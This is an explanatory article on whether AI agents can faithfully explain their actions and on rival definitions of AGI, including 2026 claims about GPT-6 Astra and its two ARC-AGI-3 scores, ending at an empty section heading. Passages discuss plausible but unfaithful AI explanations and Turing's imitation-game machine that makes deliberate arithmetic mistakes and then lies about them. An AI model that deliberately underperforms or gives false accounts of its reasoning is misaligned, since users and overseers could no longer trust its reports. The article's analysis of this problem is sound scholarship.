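# Can an AI system be a general agent that both acts and explains its own actions?

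## What does it mean for a machine to act and to explain its actions?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and selects actions that tend to bring about some outcome. Some agents also make statements about their own actions. For example, a chatbot that has booked a flight may say why it picked that one. Engineers, philosophers and psychologists are all interested in whether one system can both act competently across many kinds of task and explain truthfully why it acted as it did. The question matters in practice because people rely on a machine partly on the strength of the reasons it gives. Much of the difficulty in answering it is that "agent" and "explain" each have several meanings.

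### Agents, policies and language models

Researchers have used "agent" in conflicting ways since the term entered computer science in the 1970s, according to *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how people measure AI agents (Lassiter and Bent, 2026). Even among the leading companies, OpenAI's definition emphasizes carrying out tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes a model's control over its own process and tools.

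Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, instead of drawing a single line between agents and non-agents. These capacities include representing the environment, having goals, planning and learning from feedback. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room by wandering about, checks the floor for dust and switches itself on or off accordingly. It has such capacities only to a low degree, but they see little reason to deny that it is an agent. By contrast, a speck of dust blown across the floor by a draught is not an agent, even if it follows the same path.

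A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it has observed into an action. The vacuum cleaner's crude policy is to run when the dust level is high and stop when it is low. A designer can write a rule like that by hand. In most current systems, training produces the policy instead, by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the behaviour scores well. Nobody puts the resulting rule into words, even when the policy is excellent.

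A general agent can pursue many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. A robot vacuum cleaner falls far short of this, while a household robot that could both cook dinner and find a leaking pipe would come closer. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a deliberately minimal mathematical definition, which covers many goals but only one environment. Its agent is a policy that takes a history (everything that has happened so far) and a goal, and returns an action. A goal may be a chain of sub-goals or a choice between chains. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either fix a broken machine, step by step, or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

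The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's chance, where δ is a permitted failure rate. For example, if the best possible policy would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 81% of the time. The agent can meet this requirement without saying anything about what it is doing.

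Richens and colleagues then prove that such a policy, if it can handle goals of more than one step, contains an approximate model of the environment that an outsider can extract. The outsider gives the agent a series of either-or goals, and each choice shows which of two outcomes the agent is more likely to reach. From many such choices, the outsider can estimate how likely each action is to lead to each result. But the outsider, rather than the agent, produces this description, and it covers the world rather than the agent's reasons.

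A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and produces a likely next piece of it, called a token, which is roughly a word or part of a word. The keyboard on a phone does this in miniature when it offers the next word. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write one step of the process as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". The model reads the whole text, produces one token, and the lengthened text becomes the input to the next step. Nothing carries over between steps that the model could not rebuild from the text itself. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room whose memory vanishes every ten seconds, and who can read a whiteboard and add one word to it before each reset.

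A language model becomes an agent when engineers connect its output to a system that carries out its commands. If the model writes a command to search for flights, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. Its policy is the mapping from the text so far to the next command.

Many current models also write text for themselves, called a reasoning trace, before they answer or act. Suppose a traveller asks whether the 14:10 train will arrive in time for a four o'clock meeting. The model first writes out the length of the journey and the walk from the station, adds them up, and only then answers yes. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which special markers separate the trace from the answer. A trace reads like an explanation given in advance, and researchers now use experiments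 to test whether it is one. Levy and colleagues therefore use the term "reasoning tokens" for what the model uses and "reasoning text" for the same symbols as an English reader understands them.

### Four things people call explaining an action

The least demanding kind of explanation is a report of what the system did. A delivery robot's log may correctly record that it left the depot at nine and turned back at the bridge. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) say that agents should be able to report their actions at several levels of detail. They list this ability separately from giving reasons, which involves stating the alternatives the agent considered and why it preferred one.

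Predicting what a system will do is a different skill from explaining it, but the two are close enough that Langley and colleagues propose testing an agent's explanations by whether they help people foresee its behaviour in new situations. However, an accurate prediction may rest only on a regularity. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a language model can predict people's choices from correlations without recovering the preferences or habits of attention that produced them. Wang is writing about explanations of human decisions, but the reasoning applies equally to a machine's explanations of its own decisions.

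Justifying an action means showing that it was a good one. Langley's *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019) describes a driver who speeds, runs red lights and drives onto the pavement to get a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, and who later defends this by saying that a life mattered more than the traffic laws. Philosophers call such considerations normative reasons, meaning that they count in favour of the act whether or not they motivated anyone to do it.

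Justifying an action is different from naming what caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a corrupt finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but her motive is to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A speech about child health would justify the tax but give a false account of why she introduced it. Even an honest person can have two good reasons for an act and do it for only one of them. This possibility is central to the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that the reasons people act on cause their actions.

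A machine can do everything on this list except the last item. Suppose a self-driving taxi always takes the river road from the station to the hospital, although a motorway runs alongside. It logs its route accurately and correctly predicts that it will take the river road again tomorrow. When a passenger asks why, it replies that the river road has few traffic lights and is reasonably short. Both facts are true and make the river road a sensible choice, and Langley would like such a car to give much the same answer. But suppose the training data contained hundreds of trips along the river road and almost none on the motorway, and the learned policy favours roads that were common in training, regardless of traffic lights. A passenger who believed the explanation would expect the taxi to switch to the motorway if the city put a dozen new lights on the river road, but it would keep taking the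 river road.

An explanation can also be correct when there was no good reason for the action. If the taxi brakes hard because its cameras have classified a shadow as a child, it has no good reason to brake, but "the system detected a child" correctly names the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it.

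Any decision has many causes, so anyone explaining it must choose which to name. Wang asks anyone who claims to explain a decision to say first what the explanation is about: a preference, a rule of thumb, the information the decider attended to, or the pressure of the situation. For a neural network, one could in principle list every number in it, but few people would understand the decision any better. Bryson, in *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, points out that a bank's auditor asks for its accounts and has no use for a map of its employees' synapses. For the taxi, "the policy favours roads that were common in training" names the right cause in enough detail to be useful.

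### Explanation modules

An explanation module is the part of a system that produces statements about why the system acted, whether or not those statements are true. How likely they are to be true depends a good deal on what the module can access. The robot design in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) has one component that chooses plans based on stored beliefs about the world, and a separate Explainer that reads the record of those choices. To explain why the robot would not carry out a future request, the Explainer has to trigger a dry run of the decision procedure and find what blocks the plan.

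For the module in *Rationalization* (2017), the designers instead collected remarks that people made while performing a task, then trained a neural network to translate a machine's states and actions into similar remarks. The module explains the machine's behaviour as if a person had done it. The designers accept that anyone who needs a more accurate account may have to add other methods. In a chatbot, the same language model may both choose an action and explain it, with no separate module for explanations.

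An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision. The taxi's remark about traffic lights was plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that this combination may be the worst case when a judge relies on a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend. A listener can judge plausibility immediately, but faithfulness is harder to judge because nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision. Researchers have to use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on differing assumptions.

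People who accept the distinction still disagree about what to require of AI systems. Langley holds that after-the-fact rationalisations should not count as explanations, and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets are inadequate. That would exclude nearly every leading system today. Bryson would let vendors decide how much of a system's inner workings to expose, so long as the law holds them responsible for what the system does, and observes that people often do not know why they act either. They guess, based on a self-image partly learned from others.

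### Three separate questions

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether general intelligence includes the ability to explain oneself, whether agency includes it, and whether a given explanation is true. They are particularly easy to confuse with a chatbot, because its actions and its reasons for them appear in the same fluent prose.

Whether general intelligence requires the ability to explain one's decisions depends on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AGI is an artificial system whose competence is broad rather than confined to one kind of task, but researchers dispute how broad and how competent it must be. If explaining decisions is one of the required tasks, an AGI must be able to do it, and anyone who uses such a definition must also say whether a merely plausible explanation is enough. Under a definition like that of Richens and colleagues, an AGI doesn't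 have to explain its decisions, because only success at goals matters.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, make explainability a condition of being an agent, alongside acting on one's own beliefs and desires and acting rationally in light of them. Their example is a person who turns on the light to get to the fridge, wanting to eat and believing that the fridge is in the kitchen. An observer can explain the act by citing that desire and that belief. Wilson and colleagues require that actions be traceable to inner states, and an agent could meet that requirement without saying anything.

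Many engineering definitions don't require even that. Wilson and colleagues complain that the definition most AI researchers inherited rests on autonomy and goal-directedness. Lassiter and Bent compare agents on five dimensions, adding learning, interaction with an environment and consistency over time to those two, but not explanation. Chai and Railton treat self-reflection and communication as features of more sophisticated agency, beyond the basic profile that the vacuum cleaner partly fits.

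Whether an explanation is true does not depend on how general the system is or whether it counts as an agent. Some early expert systems, which applied hand-written rules in a narrow field, explained a conclusion by replaying the inferences that had led to it. These explanations were faithful, even though the systems had little competence. A far more capable system might give a polished explanation that has no connection to how it decided. To tell the two kinds of explanation apart, Wang suggests giving only the decision to a second program, with no access to how the first one reached it, and having it write reasons to fit. If those reasons are just as convincing, the persuasiveness of the original explanation is no evidence that it was true.

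## How is artificial general intelligence defined, and has it been reached?

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on automated arms production and the risks of new technology. Nobody took up the term for eight years, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel.

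*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the two early definitions, which disagree. Gubrud compared the machine with the human brain and wanted it to be usable almost anywhere that would otherwise need human intelligence. The book's definition required a system to solve varied problems, learn to solve new ones and understand itself to a reasonable degree, but it set no human standard. Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he still regards the human level as arbitrary.

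Later definitions differ mostly in whether they measure achievement by reward, speed of learning, paid work or resemblance to human abilities. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and much of the argument in 2026 over whether AGI had arrived came from people judging the same model by different ones.

### Reward across all computable environments

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave the most mathematical definition, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying some 70 informal definitions of intelligence, they settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned that phrase into a number. An environment, for them, is anything that answers an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze with a prize at the end. The agent's universal intelligence is

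Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, or strictly its policy. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that have a limit on total reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would collect on average in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A maze that repeats one pattern needs a shorter program than a maze with a thousand arbitrary turns. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of program length.

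Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that the weights are needed because nobody can take a plain average over E, which contains infinitely many environments of unlimited complexity. Giving simpler environments more weight also rewards agents that follow Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Suppose only two environments existed, one with K = 3 and one with K = 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.2 in the complex one gets

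0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/32 = 0.1125 + 0.00625 ≈ 0.119

A rival that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complex one gets

0.5 × 1/8 + 1.0 × 1/32 = 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.094

The rival loses, even though its unweighted average is higher (0.75 against 0.55). *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) makes the general complaint that the formula puts very high weight on the simplest problems, which are not necessarily easy. One environment with K = 3 counts as much as 128 with K = 10.

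Another difficulty is that K depends on the programming language. In a different language the two programs might swap lengths, and the rival would then win by 0.141 to 0.053. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language can alter K by at most a fixed amount, whatever the environment. This limit is more reassuring for long programs, where a few bits make little difference to the comparison, than for the short programs that get most of the weight. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) describes the choice of reference machine as highly nontrivial.

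Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure can't show whether AGI has been reached. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and it depends on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which no general method can compute. The highest score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no real computer could run. All other agents score lower, and Legg and Hutter set no score at which general intelligence begins.

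### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, objects to measuring intelligence by performance. A program that has played millions of games of chess may play superbly and still be unable to learn draughts. *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025) proposes testing instead how well a system infers rules, explores unfamiliar surroundings and acquires new skills without much practice. Accordingly, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

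The first two versions of the test consist of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few worked examples and apply it to a new case. These puzzles were hard at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered a competition on the second version and that the best scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, the version at the centre of the 2026 dispute, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to try actions, guess the goal from what happens and then plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished. An AI that needs more actions than this has learned less efficiently than a typical successful player.

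In April 2026 Chollet said that the best AI models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) presented the games as a way to warn of AGI's arrival. The following month OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

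### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition doesn't depend on how the system works internally or how it learned. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but requires only that the system match human workers.

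Such definitions are attractive because employers already judge work every day. However, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a study of how to settle claims about AGI, notes that the charter does not specify which occupations count, at what quality, under how much supervision or at what cost. A chatbot would do much better under the definition if physical jobs such as plumbing didn't count, for instance. People also disagree about whether machines must have taken over the work or need only be capable of it.

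For several years, large sums of money depended on how AGI was defined. OpenAI licensed its technology to Microsoft under terms that would end Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's revisions. The technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems able to earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In principle, a narrow program that places online advertisements could meet that definition if it made enough money.

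In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The panel never had to rule on a declaration. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms, under which it pays Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

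### Levels of breadth and performance

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems instead of looking for a single threshold for AGI. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else, while early chatbots could attempt many kinds of task but often did them poorly.

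The five performance grades are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults), Virtuoso (at least the 99th percentile) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues graded the leading chatbots of the time as Emerging AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that they considered the next grade, Competent AGI, closer to what most people had previously meant by AGI, and that no public system had reached it.

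A company could therefore truthfully call a model AGI under this scheme even when critics are right that it isn't AGI in the usual sense. The grades prevent this confusion only if people state them.

### Profiles of human abilities

Two more recent proposals use psychology to decide what a general intelligence should be able to do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on test results. An AI can score up to 10 points on each of ten abilities, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI.

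| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This approach can detect weaknesses that a test of expert knowledge would miss. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storage, because it could not form lasting memories of what happened to it. A person with that profile could help a colleague with calculus but would not remember meeting them the next morning.

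Adding up the points partly hides the problem, however. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a sum lets strength in one area make up for the complete absence of another. A system with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory would get 90%, which makes it seem close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues largely avoid this by requiring 100% for AGI itself, so the objection applies mainly to using the total as a measure of progress. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) also points out that they omit six domains found in the psychological literature, including smell, touch and bodily movement, so a system could score 100% and still be unable to do simple physical tasks such as tying a shoelace.

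Burnell and colleagues, writing at Google DeepMind with Legg among them, keep the comparison with people but give up the single total. They list ten faculties that a generally intelligent system should have:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, meaning knowledge and control of one's own thinking
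- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching between tasks
- problem solving
- social cognition

Problem solving and social cognition are composites, since each draws on several of the others.

To score a system, evaluators first give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that the answers can't have been in its training data. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty. A system that does better than 70% of them on the memory tasks is at the 70th percentile for memory.

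The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations. A system above the median on all ten would perform at least as well as half the sample on each faculty. They think even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability. They illustrate the method with three invented systems and give no profile of a real one. Good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition.

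### The claims of 2026

In early 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI already existed. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the comment at length. Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They observe that people judge each other's understanding by conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads. They add that people usually credit a stranger with general intelligence on far weaker evidence than language models have already provided.

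Much of the comment is about objections to this conclusion. One objection is that language models need vastly more data than a child. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. Another objection is that the models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that an Oracle of Delphi that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

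The chess example conflicts with Chollet's definition. If intelligence is the efficiency of learning, the faster student is more intelligent, even though both end up playing equally well. Chen and colleagues have a good case if the question is what a system can do now. Chollet's measure is better suited to predicting how a system will handle something new, which a definition of *general* intelligence presumably has to account for. The two approaches would lead to different judgments of a system that knew a great deal but learned slowly.

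Several philosophers objected in the discussion on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin argued that a look-up table pairing every possible question with a good answer would pass any typed test, yet nobody would consider it intelligent. Maudlin added that behaviour is evidence of intelligence in people partly because we know that they are people and that their answers come from a normal human brain. Knowing how a language model came about can reasonably weaken the inference from its behaviour to intelligence. A natural response is that no machine of feasible size could store answers to everything, so success on new problems must come from something better than look-up. Maudlin replied that language models are examples of how compact an unintelligent system with good outputs can be. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

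Daniel Story also objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as human-centred bias. If moving around skilfully is among the cognitive tasks that humans perform, then a system that can't do it doesn't meet their definition. The word "almost" in the definition allows some exceptions, but they would have to explain why movement is one of them.

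The dispute moved from philosophers to company executives on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was not unreasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared without qualification that AGI had arrived. Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term, according to Wu (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

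The AGI Society, a research association, examined the two claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold, so it compares Astra's known results with the tests researchers had proposed, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game. Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but nobody had tried it on several of the other proposed tests.

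The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with another model's work. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI used Astra only to formalise and check it.

### Two scores for one model

Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 drew the most attention. ARC Prize published two figures for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, using the same games but different harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test).

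In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model chooses what to write in its notes and must rely on them, rather than on its earlier reasoning, as the game goes on. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra could do. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, even at the lowest settings, and the runs cost less. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the rules and that its main trouble in the standard harness was remembering them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed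 the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap between Astra's scores as a reason to distrust the announcement. That seems too harsh, because people keep their memory between moves and customers use Astra as a complete system. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system for much the same reason. They concede that this awkwardly makes the same model more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. By that criterion, the relevant score is 62.7%, and Astra falls short.

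With its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines for longer. It called the result meaningful progress but said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which much of life lacks.

Rival companies caught up within weeks. The November 2026 scores in ARC Prize's *Results* include 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores don't establish that any model can solve the games from its own notes alone, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness and the score listed for GPT-6 is close to its score with preserved reasoning. But the test can no longer distinguish the best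 systems, and ARC Prize is planning a successor.

### Which definitions today's systems meet

The answer to whether AGI has arrived varies with the definition as follows.

| Definition | Has a system reached AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | No answer | The scale has no pass mark, and nobody can compute a real system's score |
| Skill acquisition (ARC Prize) | No | The best systems learn small closed games as efficiently as people, but the definition covers every human skill |
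| Economic work (OpenAI's charter) | Not on present evidence | Success on office and professional tasks is patchy |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | Yes at the lowest grade | Chatbots reached Emerging AGI by 2023; the Competent grade requires the level of a median skilled adult |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | No, when last scored | GPT-5 had 57 points out of 100 |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Not yet known | The framework came without a profile of any real system |
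| Almost all human cognitive tasks (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Conversation and problem-solving are enough, without autonomy or a body |

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes an even more permissive view than the one in *Nature*. He told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about, so a model trained on that single task can attempt an open-ended range of others. His claim is only about breadth. He regards the level of intelligence as a separate dimension and thinks that people who deny that AGI exists often have superintelligence in mind.

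Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees for a reason close to Chollet's. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be much more compact than a human being and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Goertzel had been working with Astra and found that it saved a lot of time but lacked a creative spark.

New evidence could change the answer soonest under the economic definition. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Wu describes as closer to real office procedures, and 59.3% on a set of complex professional tasks. It does best where the rules are clear and someone can check the answer. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept from an accountant, but for only 70 minutes at 80%.

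Evidence from outside the tests is mixed. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco run by an AI on its own, which fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. Yet employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected, while a survey by the European Central Bank found that companies making heavy use of AI were more likely than others to be adding staff. None of this shows that machines outperform people at most paid work. That claim would also be hard to confirm, since a firm may stop hiring graduates for many reasons.

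Aguilera Briones made a similar comparison using evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra existed, to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition that counts task performance and lets whoever makes the claim choose the tasks. Later ARC-AGI-3 scores have weakened the part of this finding that relied on the 24% result from the 2025 competition as evidence that machines learn new skills poorly. They don't affect the point about choosing the tasks, because "better than a person" has no definite meaning unless the person and the tasks are specified.

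### Whose interests the definitions serve

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the vagueness of the term is useful to the people who talk about AGI most. They argue that companies adopt whichever definition fits their business, and that the promise of a nearly magical technology helps them attract public money and escape responsibility for what their products do now. For example, they contrast the aim of benefiting humanity in OpenAI's charter with the $100 billion profit test.

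Later events fit the charge fairly well. While the contract with Microsoft was in force, calling something AGI had legal consequences and required proof. A little over four months after the clause disappeared, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era without naming any test. Huang, who made the stronger claim, sells the chips that such models run on. These facts don't show that either man was insincere.

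Hanna and Bender go further and deny that the term refers to any imminent technology. They describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words from other words. This description is less convincing now, because a model that can only predict words in the dismissive sense they intend should not be able to master unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people need. Their complaint about motives still holds, because a company can gain from a claim whether or not it is true.

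Aguilera Briones argues that a definition can be correct even if a company that profits from it wrote it, but that the public has a reason to ask who wrote it, who gains from a positive verdict, who decides that a system qualifies, who can check that decision and who may change the rule afterwards. The panel of experts in the 2025 contract would have been one way to check whether a system qualifies. Giving a government control of the definition does not automatically solve the problem, because a ministry or a favoured national company can have interests of its own.

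Chen and colleagues argue that the lack of a sharp line between general intelligence and its absence doesn't make the term meaningless. People can still recognise that humans clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't. Many ordinary words work this way. Some men are plainly bald, for example, though nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald.

This is a good answer to the charge of emptiness, but it addresses only part of the disagreement. People who disagree about a borderline case of baldness are all judging the person's hair. With AGI, the criteria themselves differ. Chollet defines it by how quickly a system learns, OpenAI's charter by what work the system can do, and Hendrycks and colleagues by how its abilities compare with an educated person's. Aguilera Briones describes these as measures of three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same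 one. More results from Astra could therefore not settle which quantity the term should refer to, even if they showed that it learns faster or works better than anyone thought.

The choice of definition has a large effect on forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement about when AGI will come. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

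## Does any definition of AGI require a system to explain itself?

In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of its own thoughts and feelings and "know that it had written it". Turing (1950) answered him in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

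Turing replied that Jefferson's demand, taken strictly, means one would have to be the machine to know that it thinks, and that the same would be true of other people. Examiners already use a practical substitute when they question a student aloud to find out whether the student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

Turing imagines examining a machine in this way about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick probably wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one.

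A recording could not keep this up, because the examiner can suggest any alternative. The answers require knowledge of metre, word associations and what people find flattering. But the examiner asks only whether the words are good ones, not how the machine came to write them. The line is Shakespeare's, and a machine that had copied it out of an anthology could give the same answers. They would be sound literary criticism, but they would not explain why the machine wrote "summer's", which it did because it was copying Shakespeare.

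The imitation game can also reward false explanations. One objection was that a judge could identify the machine by giving it arithmetic problems, because it would never get one wrong. Turing replied that the machine would make deliberate mistakes to confuse the judge. If the judge then asked about a mistake, admitting that it was deliberate would lose the machine the game, so it might do better to claim that it forgot to carry the one.

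### General intelligence as the creation of explanations

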